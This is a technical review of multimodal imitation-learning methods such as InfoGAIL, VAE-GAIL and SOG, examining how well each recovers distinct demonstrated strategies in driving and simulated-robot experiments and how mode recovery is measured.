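### InfoGAIL at the wheel

The main experiments used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. A person drove the car to produce the demonstrations. A network already trained on photographs turned the camera image into visual features. The policy received these features and ten numbers describing the car's velocity, its last two actions and its damage. It controlled steering, acceleration and braking.

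In the *turn* task, the driver takes a bend in the inside or outside lane, and in the *pass* task, the driver overtakes another car on the left or right. There were 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each, and the latent code had two equally likely values. Training started from a cloned policy and added a constant reward for every step to discourage crashes, which end the episode.

At first the two codes made no visible difference, and the car often crashed or left its lane, which Li and colleagues attribute to starting from a cloned policy. The paths under the two codes then separated until, with a few exceptions, the car took the inside lane under one code and the outside lane under the other, or, in the passing task, passed on the right under one and on the left under the other. In that task, the average distance driven before a collision, measured over 60 rollouts, also rose. The plots of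 these paths are the most direct evidence that InfoGAIL recovered both strategies, because they show what the policy did under each code.

Li and colleagues also tried a code halfway between the two codes in the turning task, and concluded that the policy could to some extent handle codes not used in training. An intermediate path between two lanes is harmless. They report no such test for passing, where an intermediate path could lead into the other car.

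For comparison, the inventors trained a car to pass with GAIL's original objective, without the information term. It overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Drivers who overtake on the left are also on the left once they are ahead, so the swing probably let the policy match some state-action pairs from those demonstrations without passing on that side. In the plotted rollouts, GAIL therefore combined pieces of two experts' trajectories into one, like the car that changes sides at the bridge, and also failed to learn to pass on the left.

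The paper doesn't give the share of GAIL's rollouts that swung left or make clear whether GAIL was trained with the Wasserstein critic and constant reward used for InfoGAIL. If it wasn't, the information term was not the only difference between the two methods.

### What the 81.9% measures

The paper reports only one number about the codes, from the passing task. Li and colleagues gave the code predictor state-action pairs from the demonstrations and counted how often the predicted code matched the side on which the driver passed.

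| Method | Accuracy on passing side |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| K-means | 55.4% |
| PCA | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| SVM | 85.8% |
| CNN | 90.8% |

K-means groups similar data points, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. Neither uses labels. The support vector machine (SVM) and the convolutional neural network (CNN) are classifiers that normally learn from labelled examples. InfoGAIL had no labels, but its accuracy was much closer to that of the classifiers than to that of K-means and PCA. In the turning task, its predictor was right for almost all pairs.

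Some of the errors in passing may be unavoidable, because a car that is still approaching has not yet committed to a side. If the approach made up 36% of the pairs, a predictor that guessed during the approach and was always right afterwards would match InfoGAIL's 81.9%. But the CNN scored 90.8%, so at most 18% of the pairs can be pure guesswork, and some pairs that InfoGAIL's predictor got wrong did contain a clue to the side.

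The accuracy figure measures how well the predictor classifies the expert's data, not how many strategies the policy covers. It is still some evidence about the policy, because the predictor learns only from the policy's rollouts and could hardly sort the expert's passes by side if the two codes produced behaviour unrelated to that difference. But it could also sort them correctly if the policy lacked a strategy. Suppose the policy always passes on the right, leaving a wide gap under code 1 and a narrow gap under code 2. The car is further left when the gap is narrow, so the predictor may learn to associate positions further left with code 2. The expert's passes on the left are further left still, so the predictor would assign them to code 2. It would assign every pass on the right with a wide gap to code 1, and could reach a high accuracy although the policy never passes on the left. In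 the actual experiment, the plotted trajectories rule this out, so the case for coverage depends on them.

### An ablation without codes

In another of the paper's experiments, none of the policies had a latent code, not even the one called "InfoGAIL". Li and colleagues trained the policies on 20 demonstrations of 500 frames from a person who drove as fast as possible without colliding, then measured how far each policy drove along a track with other cars. The full version of "InfoGAIL" averaged a distance of 1,227, GAIL 914, behaviour cloning 702 and the human driver 1,204. The gap between GAIL and "InfoGAIL" comes entirely from the other additions: the Wasserstein critic, the store of earlier rollouts and an extra reward, in this case for driving faster.

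Removing the stored rollouts reduced the distance the most, by 16%. Removing the extra reward reduced it by 8%, and replacing the Wasserstein critic with an ordinary discriminator reduced it by 4%. Distance does not measure mode collapse, so these results cannot establish whether the critic also reduced it, as Li and colleagues had hoped.

All three papers appeared at NIPS 2017, which published its reviewers' reports. One reviewer of InfoGAIL found it hard to isolate the paper's core contribution, the latent variables, because the method combined so many ideas. The same reviewer objected that the name "InfoGAIL" covered both the simple algorithm and the version with all the additions. Another thought the abstract overstated the results, and would not have described passing on the left and passing on the right as different driving styles.

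### Latent intentions on simulated robots

Hausman and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison. Their baseline was GAIL with the code still among the policy's inputs but without the latent intention cost, the term that rewards the policy for making the code predictable. They tested GAIL with and without this term on a two-jointed arm that reaches for targets (Reacher), a two-legged walker and a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom. For the walker, they trained a separate expert for each skill by reinforcement learning and pooled the experts' state-action pairs. The humanoid's demonstrations also combined three expert policies.

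| Task | Code | Without the intention term | With the intention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, two targets | Two values | One target | Both targets |
| Reacher, two targets | Continuous | One target | Both targets |
| Reacher, four targets | Four values | Two targets | All four targets |
| Reacher, four targets | Continuous | Two targets | Two targets |
| Walker: run forwards, run backwards, jump | Three values | Jumping only | All three, about as well as the experts |
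| Humanoid: run forwards, run backwards, balance | Three values | Balancing only | Forwards and balancing almost as well as the experts, backwards worse |

Without the term, the walker always jumped and the humanoid always balanced, whatever latent code they were given. This is mode dropping in the strict sense, because a policy that had only averaged its experts' actions would not have produced a recognisable skill. Balancing may be the easiest of the humanoid's three skills to learn, in which case the policy would settle on it first and then rarely try the others. Hausman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

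With the term, the arm's behaviour under its two codes began to separate after about 1,000 training iterations, and the arm then consistently reached a different target under each code. The walker ran forwards under one code, jumped under another and ran backwards under a third. The humanoid's codes also covered the demonstrated behaviours and kept them separate, but the humanoid did not learn to run backwards as well as the expert.

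For the walker and the humanoid, Hausman and colleagues measured the task reward earned under each code. This is the closest any of the three papers comes to measuring mode recovery, because a code scores well only if the policy performs the matching skill competently. However, someone has to decide which skill to match to each code. A reviewer for NIPS (2017) asked how Hausman and colleagues had done this and guessed that they had done it by hand. Matching by hand does no harm if every code gets a different skill.

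Another reviewer found the results good but not impressive, because the expert's behaviours were so clearly separated, and suggested trying different styles of walking forwards. The objection matters for a predictor that receives one state-action pair at a time. Such a predictor can use a walker's velocity to distinguish running forwards from running backwards almost at once, but two styles of walking, like passes on the left and right, may share many states.

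### A continuous code and a spare code

Hausman and colleagues tested the continuous code by running the policy with codes from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. When there were two targets, the policy reached both. When there were four, it reached only two, the same number as the baseline without the intention term. They attribute the failure to the greater difficulty of the four-target task, but the four-valued code succeeded on that task. The result is consistent with the theory that information about the code does not ensure coverage.

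The baseline policy reached two of the four targets, so it kept more than one strategy even though it had no incentive to use the code. Hausman and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the demonstrations, most of which the policy tries to imitate even without that incentive. GAIL's mode collapse was therefore only partial in this task, although it was complete in the others.

In the experiment with one target and two codes, the arm reached the target by two routes, although the demonstrations showed only one. To make two routes easier to learn, Hausman and colleagues trained on only a subset of the expert's state-action pairs. With fewer pairs, the discriminator probably had less evidence against routes the expert did not take.

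The inventors present the second route as a useful new way to do the same task, but it is an error for someone who wants to know how the expert behaves. They add that the same thing can happen with several targets if there are more codes than targets. Finding two distinct behaviours under two codes therefore does not prove that the expert had two strategies.

In Hausman and colleagues' last experiment, a robot arm had to grasp a block and push it to a goal. The demonstrations showed grasping and pushing separately, and the learned policy had a code for each. Once the arm had grasped the block, a person changed the code, and the arm then pushed. Hausman and colleagues present this as a first step towards learning tasks made of several parts. One reviewer replied that recordings already divided into grasping and pushing make the problem much easier than a continuous recording would, because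 the learner does not have to find where one skill ends and the next begins.

### VAE-GAIL on a walker and a humanoid

Wang and colleagues used many more demonstrators. In a preliminary test, they trained policies to move a simulated robot arm to random places and recorded 30 demonstrations from each of 50 policies, keeping another ten policies for testing. The policy from the first stage of VAE-GAIL, which clones the demonstrations using a code, was good enough by itself. The test therefore shows that the codes carry useful information about where to reach, but it provides no evidence about adversarial training.

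In the harder walker experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies to move at −1, 0, 1 or 3 metres per second, some of them at several speeds depending on a label. The policies developed idiosyncratic gaits because the reward specified little besides speed, and because their random seeds and initial amounts of exploration differed. The training set contained 1,200 ten-second demonstrations, 20 from each policy.

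On these data, the cloned policy reproduced some demonstrations but generally did poorly. Wang and colleagues then trained GAIL with the same architecture and settings. They report that it mixed different behaviours instead of producing coherent trajectories, and that its behaviour was far less diverse. GAIL appears to have both blended strategies and dropped some. Their evidence for the lower diversity is a video, and they do not count the gaits that GAIL reproduced.

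The numerical test compares VAE-GAIL with its first stage. Wang and colleagues took 660 demonstrations from the training set, 11 for each of the 60 policies. They encoded each demonstration, ran the learned policy with the resulting code, and measured the absolute difference between the average speeds of the demonstration and the imitation. The adversarial stage greatly reduced this error and made the controller more reliable.

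A small speed error rules out collapse to a single speed. If the demonstrations were spread evenly over the four target speeds, a policy that always moved at the same speed would have an average error of at least 1.25 metres per second. But the measure cannot detect the loss of a gait. If one demonstrator strides and another hops, both at 1 metre per second, a policy that strides at that speed in both cases has no speed error.

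Plain GAIL could not be tested this way, because it has no code specifying which demonstration to imitate. A fair comparison would have to cover the whole range of behaviour, for instance by comparing the spread of GAIL's speeds with that of the demonstrators. Wang and colleagues had plotted the codes of the demonstrations on a two-dimensional map, where they formed clear clusters by speed and neighbouring points tended to share a style of movement. A reviewer for NIPS (2017) suggested plotting trajectories from GAIL in the same way. If GAIL had collapsed, its trajectories should occupy only a few of the clusters. Without that addition, the map shows only what the encoder distinguishes and gives no evidence of what any policy can do.

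Another reviewer noted that the comparison with GAIL was only qualitative and covered a single task, and asked whether GAIL would work as well as VAE-GAIL if it were trained separately for each style or target speed. That test would show how much of GAIL's poor results came from the mixture of behaviours and how much from the difficulty of the task. A third reviewer called the evaluation largely subjective. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of adversarially trained models is hard to measure, and offer the speed error as a substitute measure.

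The humanoid had 62 degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues trained six neural-network controllers to imitate human styles of movement from motion-capture recordings, including a simple walk, a drunken walk and an old person's walk, and used them to produce 250 demonstrations. The differences between these styles are closer to the subtle ones that Hausman and colleagues' reviewer had asked for. The test demonstrations came from five other controllers, three of them trained on styles that also occur in the training set.

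Cloning with a code worked surprisingly well on the humanoid, but the result was not robust enough for practical use. Wang and colleagues counted how often the humanoid fell before the end of an episode and found that the adversarial stage made it much more stable. This count measures competence rather than variety, since a humanoid that walked normally under every code would also stay upright. Only the videos show that it kept the different styles. They could often, but not always, make it change style in mid-episode by blending one code into another over 20 steps. Wang and colleagues report no GAIL baseline for the humanoid.

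### Repeated runs and unknown strategies

Three groups saw GAIL lose or mix strategies, on a simulated car, an arm and walking bodies, so the failure does not appear to be a fault in one implementation. Hausman and colleagues changed only the information term in their experiments, so that term itself can probably prevent the loss of strategies. But none of the three papers reports the share of training runs in which every strategy survived, so we don't know how often the codes work. If a method succeeded in only half of its runs, three runs would still produce at least one success 88% of the time.

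Later work suggests that variation between runs can matter. *Co-GAIL* (2021), which applies a similar method to robots that work with people, found that drawing codes at random might give unstable results from one random seed to the next. Its code consists of two continuous numbers. *Co-GAIL* therefore divided the range of codes into 25 grid points and used them in turn, with a little noise, so that the stored rollouts would cover most of the policy's strategies. If each of 25 rollouts drew its code at random from 25 equally likely codes, about nine codes would never be used. Such gaps are much less likely with the two or three codes of the InfoGAIL experiments, although other sources of variation between runs remain.

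Li, Song and Ermon released the source code for their two driving tasks, along with the training data and one set of trained weights per task. Anyone can easily check the published behaviour by setting the latent code to 0 or 1 and watching which side or lane the car takes. Measuring how often training succeeds, however, would require training the policy again many times.

The experiments also give little evidence of how the methods handle demonstrations whose strategies nobody knows beforehand. Li and colleagues always gave InfoGAIL the correct number of codes. Two of its three NIPS reviewers asked what would happen with the wrong number, and one proposed repeating the circles experiment with two, four, five or ten codes, but the published paper uses only three. VAE-GAIL does not need this number, but Wang and colleagues had trained the demonstrators themselves and knew which policy had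 produced each recording. Researchers working with recordings of people usually know neither the number of strategies nor which one produced each recording, so they cannot easily tell whether the codes match the real strategies, split one in two or miss one altogether.

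## Tests against rival methods on tasks with known strategies

Vahabpour and colleagues tested InfoGAIL, VAE-GAIL and a method of their own on the same simulated tasks, a comparison that the inventors of the two older methods had not made. They knew how many strategies the expert used and had a reward function for each, so they could check every code against a strategy. InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL did far worse than their original papers suggest, although the way Vahabpour and colleagues trained them may explain part of the gap.

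### Searching for the code behind each demonstration

The new method, called the self-organizing generative model (SOG), has no encoder or code predictor and instead searches for the code that fits each demonstration best. The policy is a network $f_\theta(s,c)$ that outputs one action, and each round of training has three steps:

1. Sample state-action pairs from the demonstrations and collect candidate codes. For a discrete code, the candidates are all its values. For a continuous code, they are random draws from the prior.
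2. For each demonstration, compute the squared error between the recorded actions and the policy's actions under every candidate, and keep the code with the smallest error. The same code has to serve for the whole trajectory.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the error under the chosen codes.

The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOG}} = \sum_{\tau}\,\min_{c}\,\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\lVert f_\theta(s,c)-a\rVert^2$$

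Suppose a left turn is −1 and a right turn is +1, and an untrained policy steers −0.1 under code 1 and +0.1 under code 2. For a demonstration of a left turn, the squared error is 0.81 under code 1 and 1.21 under code 2, so code 1 fits better. For a right turn, code 2 fits better. Training then moves the steering under code 1 towards −1 and under code 2 towards +1, so a small chance difference grows into two strategies.

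A policy that always turned left would have a squared error of 4 on every right turn, so the loss penalises dropping a strategy whatever the policy currently does. The loss also solves the road whose lanes merge on a bridge, because a policy that changed sides under both codes would get one turn wrong in every demonstration, whichever code the search picked.

SOG is related to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. Ordinary EM trains on every code in proportion to how probable it is for a given demonstration. Hard EM trains only on the most probable code, much as K-means assigns each data point to a single cluster. Vahabpour and colleagues show that SOG is the same as hard EM if all codes are equally likely beforehand, and that both agree with ordinary EM if the expert's actions scatter very little around the policy's output. In the example above,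 with a scatter of 0.2, ordinary EM would give the better code a probability of 99%, so training on that code alone would change almost nothing. With a scatter of 1, the probability would be only 55%.

Steps 2 and 3 both lower the same loss, so training should converge, but hard EM can converge to a poor solution. If the policy starts at 0 under code 1 and +3 under code 2, code 1 has the smaller error for both left and right turns. Code 2 is then never chosen, and under code 1 the policy keeps steering at the average, into the car ahead. Because the codes share a network, training on code 1 may still shift the output under code 2 enough for it to be chosen, but the loss doesn't ensure this. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* used a mixture of policies trained by EM as one baseline on an obstacle-avoidance task. Like several other baselines, the mixture either had a low success rate or left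 out some of the strategies.

The search also takes much more computation when a continuous code has several dimensions. With ten candidates per dimension, a three-dimensional code has 1,000 combinations. Vahabpour and colleagues therefore also offer a version that searches a few dimensions at a time. Searching one at a time would need only 30 candidates here.

On its own, SOG is a form of behaviour cloning (SOG-BC). SOG-GAIL adds an adversarial loss, so each policy update minimises

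$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAIL}} + \lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOG}}$$

The discriminator is the standard one from GAIL and does not receive the code, and the objective has no mutual-information term, so only the cloning loss ties the codes to strategies.

### Matching codes to strategies

The first task is the three circles from the InfoGAIL paper. Six others use simulated bodies that move forwards or backwards, in six directions, or at six speeds. To score a policy, Vahabpour and colleagues assign each code to a different strategy, choosing the assignment with the highest total reward. They then average the rewards over 100 rollouts. On the circles, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of the 1,000 steps, depending on how close it is to its assigned path.

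The matching removes the arbitrary numbering of the codes, and the score tests coverage, separation and competence together.

| Task | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 766 | 912 | 992 | 986 | 998 |
| Ant-Fwd-Back | 221 | −385 | 1,165 | 1,101 | 1,069 |
| Ant-Dir-6 | −15 | −573 | 1,073 | 1,023 | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah-Fwd-Back | 484 | 84 | 222 | 1,533 | 1,686 |
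| Humanoid-Dir-6 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 5,996 | 5,458 | 6,207 |
| Walker2d-Vel-6 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,915 | 1,699 | 1,965 |
| Hopper-Vel-6 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,222 | 2,015 | 2,230 |

SOG-GAIL earned at least 86% of the expert's reward on every task. InfoGAIL never got above 77%, and VAE-GAIL exceeded 61% only on the circles. SOG-BC beat the expert or came within 4% of its reward on six tasks, but it did worse than InfoGAIL on the two-way HalfCheetah. Vahabpour and colleagues attribute SOG-BC's weaker result there to the difficulty of the task, which GAIL makes easier through exploration.

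The reported spread between rollouts gives some clues about what went wrong that the averages alone do not. On the circles, InfoGAIL's standard deviation was 68. If it had followed two circles perfectly and missed the third, the same average would have come with a standard deviation of about 330, so it must have followed all three paths inexactly or followed some compromise between them. On the two-way HalfCheetah, its standard deviation was 919, which is consistent with a policy that learned one direction and lost the other. For example, half of the rollouts could have earned about 1,400 and half about −435.

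Lost strategies alone do not easily explain VAE-GAIL's negative scores on the two Ant tasks. If the reward were simply speed in the assigned direction, an ant that ran the same way under both codes would average zero, because it would gain as much under one code as it lost under the other. The best assignment of codes to directions could never average below zero. The scores of −385 and −573 must therefore include other penalties, such as one for effort, and they suggest that the policy had trouble controlling the body at all.

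### A reaching arm and a range of speeds

Two more tasks have a continuous range of strategies, which can't be matched to a list of codes. In FetchReach, the expert moves a robot arm to random points in a cube. Vahabpour and colleagues estimated the entropy of the points each policy reached, which is highest when the points fill the cube evenly. They also encoded expert trajectories and measured how often the arm reached the expert's target, called the hit rate. InfoGAIL has no hit rate because it has no encoder.

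| Measure | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.27 | 0.85 | 2.05 | 1.89 | 2.18 |
| Hit rate | – | 18.6% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

A difference in entropy can be converted into a ratio of volumes. VAE-GAIL's points were as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 26% of the expert's volume, and InfoGAIL's as if over 15%. But Vahabpour and colleagues moved any points that fell outside the cube onto its surface before estimating the entropy, so an arm that went in many directions but overshot would also get a low figure.

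In HalfCheetah-Vel, the expert runs at speeds between 1.5 and 3. The mutual information between code and speed was 0.145 nats for InfoGAIL, 0.750 for VAE-GAIL, 1.431 for SOG-GAIL and 1.584 for SOG-BC. A code that perfectly distinguished two equally common speeds would score 0.693, and one that distinguished five would score 1.609. VAE-GAIL's figure was calculated from the target speed of the encoded demonstration instead of the code. Because that speed affects the policy only through the code, this can lower the figure but not raise it.

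InfoGAIL's low figure shows that its code failed to capture speed, the one factor that varied in the demonstrations by design. The policy may still have used the code, for example to control the gait.

### Was the comparison fair?

Vahabpour and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and one of their decisions may have handicapped InfoGAIL. They pretrained every adversarial policy by behaviour cloning, and gave SOG-GAIL the codes that its own search had found. InfoGAIL cannot infer codes before training, so they gave it random ones.

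A random code contains no information about the demonstrated action, so pretraining teaches the policy to ignore the code and blend the strategies. The information term helps little at that point, because if behaviour is the same under all codes, the best predictor gives every code the same probability and every action gets the same information reward. The policy starts to separate its codes only after small chance differences in behaviour appear between them.

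The codes can still separate despite this handicap. In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, the two codes separated after pretraining with behavioral cloning, though that training also used a Wasserstein critic and an extra reward. A useful control would have been to pretrain InfoGAIL with the codes that SOG found, or to keep a cloning loss in InfoGAIL throughout training, as SOG-GAIL does. Without such a control, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the information term and how much from the starting point.

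VAE-GAIL may have been at a disadvantage too, because Vahabpour and colleagues describe pretraining the policy network itself, whereas Wang and colleagues froze their cloned policy and trained only a correction to it. The hit rate of 18.6% is also surprisingly low, since cloning with a code from the encoder had been enough for the original reaching task. The arms and data were different, but the method may not be responsible for all of that failure.

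Other choices made the comparison more even. All the methods used the same network architectures. Vahabpour and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 for both InfoGAIL's information term and SOG-GAIL's cloning loss, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain InfoGAIL's scores.

They ran four random seeds and reported the best training iteration, judged by the true reward. Someone imitating real people has no such reward and so could not identify that iteration. But the selection raises the scores of all methods, including the baselines, so InfoGAIL's 221 on the two-way Ant comes from its best iteration, not an unlucky moment in training. The results do not include the share of runs that recovered every strategy, so they do not show how reliably SOG works.

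SOG-GAIL kept the strategies apart even though it uses GAIL's ordinary discriminator, which cannot check whether a code matches a strategy. An adversarial loss evidently need not cause collapse if another loss links each demonstration to a code. Vahabpour and colleagues similarly conclude that their method gets its variety from cloning, whereas InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL change the adversarial objective to encourage variety.

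### What the adversarial loss adds

SOG-BC scored higher than the version with GAIL on every task but one, so these results give little reason to add GAIL. The demonstrations were evidently good enough for cloning to match the expert when test conditions resembled those in the recordings. Two further tests used different conditions.

Vahabpour and colleagues switched the latent code during a run of the six-direction Ant. Every demonstration keeps to one direction, so changing direction leads to states the expert never visited. The ant trained with SOG-BC often fell on sharp turns, which ended the episode, while the one trained with SOG-GAIL switched between all six directions.

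In the second test, the researchers replaced 20% of the actions with random ones. Without the random actions, a larger weight on the cloning loss improved the score on every task except the two-way HalfCheetah, but with them, larger weights worsened the results on several tasks. Both findings fit the reasoning behind VAE-GAIL and mean that scores from rollouts without random actions understate the value of the adversarial loss.

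### Other measures of mode recovery

Later papers use different measures, which can rank the same policies differently. Suppose the expert passes a slower car equally often on the left and right. A safe pass on the assigned side earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The table compares four policies with two codes.

| Policy | Matched reward | Best-strategy score | Entropy of strategies | Valid coverage | Information between code and side |
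|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes safely on the left under both codes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passes safely on a random side under both codes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |
| Has one code per side but crashes half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Has one code per side and passes safely | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |

The matched reward is Vahabpour and colleagues' score. It is the only measure in the table that singles out the last policy, but the other three policies score the same even though the first lacks coverage, the second lacks separation and the third lacks competence. It also sums raw rewards, so a strategy with low rewards has little effect on the total. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by running each strategy 100 times and dividing its reward by the expert's, so 1 means as good as the expert.

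The best-strategy score compares each rollout with whichever strategy it matches best, so it doesn't detect when a policy has lost a strategy. For a similar reason, *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018) measures both the return and how well the policy reaches the four goals in its test task. A version of GAIL whose policy could have several peaks, and so represent several strategies, still failed on the second measure because the peaks collapsed together during training.

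Entropy is zero if every rollout follows the same strategy and highest if all strategies are equally common. It can mislead in two ways. A policy that has a good code for each side but passes on the left in 90% of rollouts has an entropy of only 0.325, even though it can still pass on both sides. And a policy that moves at random can have a high entropy without being able to do the task. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, suspect this problem in a box-stacking task, where their cloned baseline had a competitive entropy for the third box but often failed with the first two.

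Trivedi and colleagues also found that the result of a comparison can depend on tuning. Their method steers a cloned policy with generated descriptions of behaviour. On a task of aligning boxes, the baseline succeeded in 66% of runs with an entropy of 0.47. Their method succeeded in 80% of runs with an entropy of 0.42 when tuned for success, and in 72% with an entropy of 0.61 when tuned for entropy.

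*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* uses valid coverage, the share of strategies that appear in at least one successful rollout. Failed rollouts don't count, but one success per strategy is enough for a score of 1.00, so coverage is only informative alongside a success rate. On one of the paper's synthetic tasks, a cloned policy with a VAE code had a coverage of 1.00 over 200 episodes per test but failed in 52% of them.

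### InfoGAIL in later comparisons

*DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough later test of InfoGAIL. It compares GAIL, InfoGAIL and other baselines with its own method, which trains a diffusion policy adversarially and has no latent code. The comparison covers six tasks with two to eight strategies each, using five random seeds and 50 episodes per seed. For the simulated robots, the score is the return for the best-matching strategy as a fraction of the expert's. For the mazes, it is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches any goal. Each cell in the table gives the score and then the entropy of the strategies.

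| Task | Strategies | Highest possible entropy | GAIL | InfoGAIL | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 1.02 / 0.61 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.78 / 0.41 |
| Medium maze | 3 | 1.10 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
| Large maze | 5 | 1.61 | 0.94 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 1.05 | 1.00 / 1.04 |
| Ant | 4 | 1.39 | 0.01 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 1.04 | 0.56 / 1.21 |
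| AntGoal | 8 | 2.08 | 0.57 / 1.51 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.67 / 1.73 |

GAIL clearly dropped modes on the first four tasks, scoring well but almost always following a single strategy. InfoGAIL was more varied on all four, and in the medium maze it was no less successful. This is the best evidence from a rival group that InfoGAIL reduces collapse. On the other three tasks, InfoGAIL was less competent than GAIL by 0.17 to 0.31.

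The Ant results show why entropy should be reported alongside return. GAIL had close to the maximum entropy on Ant but earned 1% of the expert's return. Choi and colleagues explain that failed training often produces nearly random behaviour, which counts as diverse. InfoGAIL also failed on this task, as it had on Vahabpour and colleagues' six-direction Ant task.

Choi and colleagues also trained the methods on demonstrations of a single strategy. With ten demonstrations, InfoGAIL scored 0.23 on Ant and 0.64 on AntGoal, while GAIL scored 0.50 and 0.92. InfoGAIL did worse than GAIL even with only one strategy to learn, so the difficulty of handling several strategies cannot fully explain its low scores elsewhere.

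One possible reason is that Choi and colleagues gave InfoGAIL eight codes on every task, which is the correct number only for AntGoal with all its goals. In the single-strategy test, seven codes were therefore spare, but the information term still rewarded the policy for behaving differently under each one. Matching the number of codes to the number of strategies does not guarantee success either. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, a related method with four codes missed some of the four strategies because its predictor sometimes treated small differences between nearby states as separate modes. On AntGoal, where the number of codes was correct, InfoGAIL had higher entropy than GAIL but a lower score.

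The results for variety are less favourable on a third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is a distance between the expert's and the policy's distributions of state-action pairs. Compared with GAIL, InfoGAIL lowered MMD from 0.385 to 0.192 on AntGoal and from 0.165 to 0.099 on Walker2d. Its MMD was no better than GAIL's on the other four tasks, and was clearly worse in the large maze, even though InfoGAIL visited more of the goals there. This could happen if InfoGAIL reached the goals by routes unlike the expert's.

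All three measures pool the rollouts from different codes, so they cannot show whether each code had its own strategy, the point on which Vahabpour and colleagues criticized InfoGAIL most harshly. Both papers report that InfoGAIL carries out the individual strategies poorly. Choi and colleagues also found it more varied than GAIL, a comparison Vahabpour and colleagues did not make because they had no plain GAIL baseline. Choi and colleagues did not test VAE-GAIL, so their results have no bearing on the case against it.

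### Behaviours between the demonstrations

Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, tested InfoGAIL on the harder problem of producing behaviours that lie between or beyond the demonstrated ones. They gave it a continuous two-dimensional code. One quantity varied in each task (running speed, where a robot arm puts an object, or the distance at which a car overtakes). They divided its range into five intervals and used five demonstrations from each training interval. To test interpolation, they trained on the first, third and fifth intervals and looked for behaviours in the second and fourth. To test extrapolation, they trained on the second and fourth and looked for behaviours in the first and fifth.

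To calculate the recovery error, Sreeramdass and colleagues draw between 10 and 50 codes at random, run the policy with each, and take the distance from the desired value to the nearest result. The error reflects coverage of the range but not separation, and a policy that behaved erratically could get close by luck, so they also report the task reward.

Their own method restricts the information term to differences that matter for the task. With 50 codes, its error was 18.3% lower than the next best variant's for interpolation and 24.6% lower for extrapolation, though it had no clear advantage in interpolating running speeds. The test values were absent from the training data, so these results do not show that InfoGAIL loses demonstrated strategies.

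A small navigation example in the same paper is more directly relevant to collapse. The demonstrations start at one point, pass through a gate at different heights and end at the same goal. When Sreeramdass and colleagues gave InfoGAIL's information term a high weight, many trajectories bunched together and others strayed in arbitrary directions. The predictor had assigned very different codes to states close to the starting point, so the policy could make its code recognisable there without taking a different route through the gate.

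Sreeramdass and colleagues also tried giving the code to InfoGAIL's discriminator, as VAE-GAIL does, but they used InfoGAIL's own predictor to assign codes to the demonstrations. This lowered the error for running speeds and mostly raised it for the car and the arm. They suggest that the code had captured arbitrary differences in the car and arm tasks, in which case the discriminator would have compared the policy with the wrong demonstrations.

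## Tests with unequal strategies and a few labels

Real recordings seldom contain every strategy equally often. Dogs walk far more than they jump, and motorway drivers keep to their lane most of the time. But InfoGAIL normally draws its codes with equal probability, and this mismatch can make dropping a rare strategy the better solution, even if training works perfectly.

### Two equal codes for a 90–10 expert

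Suppose the expert uses strategy A in 90% of the demonstrations and strategy B in 10%, and InfoGAIL has two equally likely codes. If each strategy has its own code, the policy uses B half the time, and the JS divergence between the expert's distribution (0.9, 0.1) and the policy's (0.5, 0.5) is 0.102. If the policy uses A under both codes, the divergence is only 0.036, so the adversarial term favours dropping B. This holds whenever B makes up less than about 17% of the demonstrations.

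If A always looked the same, the information term would favour separate codes for A and B. The adversarial objective contains twice the divergence, so separate codes would raise it by 0.13, but they would also add 0.693 nats of information. Any weight above 0.19 on the information term would therefore preserve B. But if A has two variants, such as a close pass and a wide one, the codes can represent those instead and add just as much information.

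| What the policy does | Share of A and B | JS divergence | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for A, one for B | 50–50 | 0.102 | 0.693 |
| Two variants of A | 100–0 | 0.036 | 0.693 |
| One variant of A under code 1; another variant (80%) and B (20%) under code 2 | 90–10 | 0 | 0.693 |

The third policy is the best possible under both terms, and it still doesn't give B a code of its own.

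One solution is to add codes. With ten equally likely codes, the policy could use nine for A and one for B and match the expert exactly. Hausman and colleagues expect more code values to make behaviour more diverse, but here most of the extra diversity would be variants of A. Matching the frequency of a strategy found in one demonstration out of 200 would require about 200 codes.

### Learning how often to use each code

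The other option is to change the code probabilities. Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) did this for images in *Elastic-InfoGAN*. They had found that InfoGAN, when trained on handwritten digits with unequal frequencies, used several codes for the same digit and mixed different digits under one code. Their method starts with equal probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the $K$ codes and adjusts them during training.

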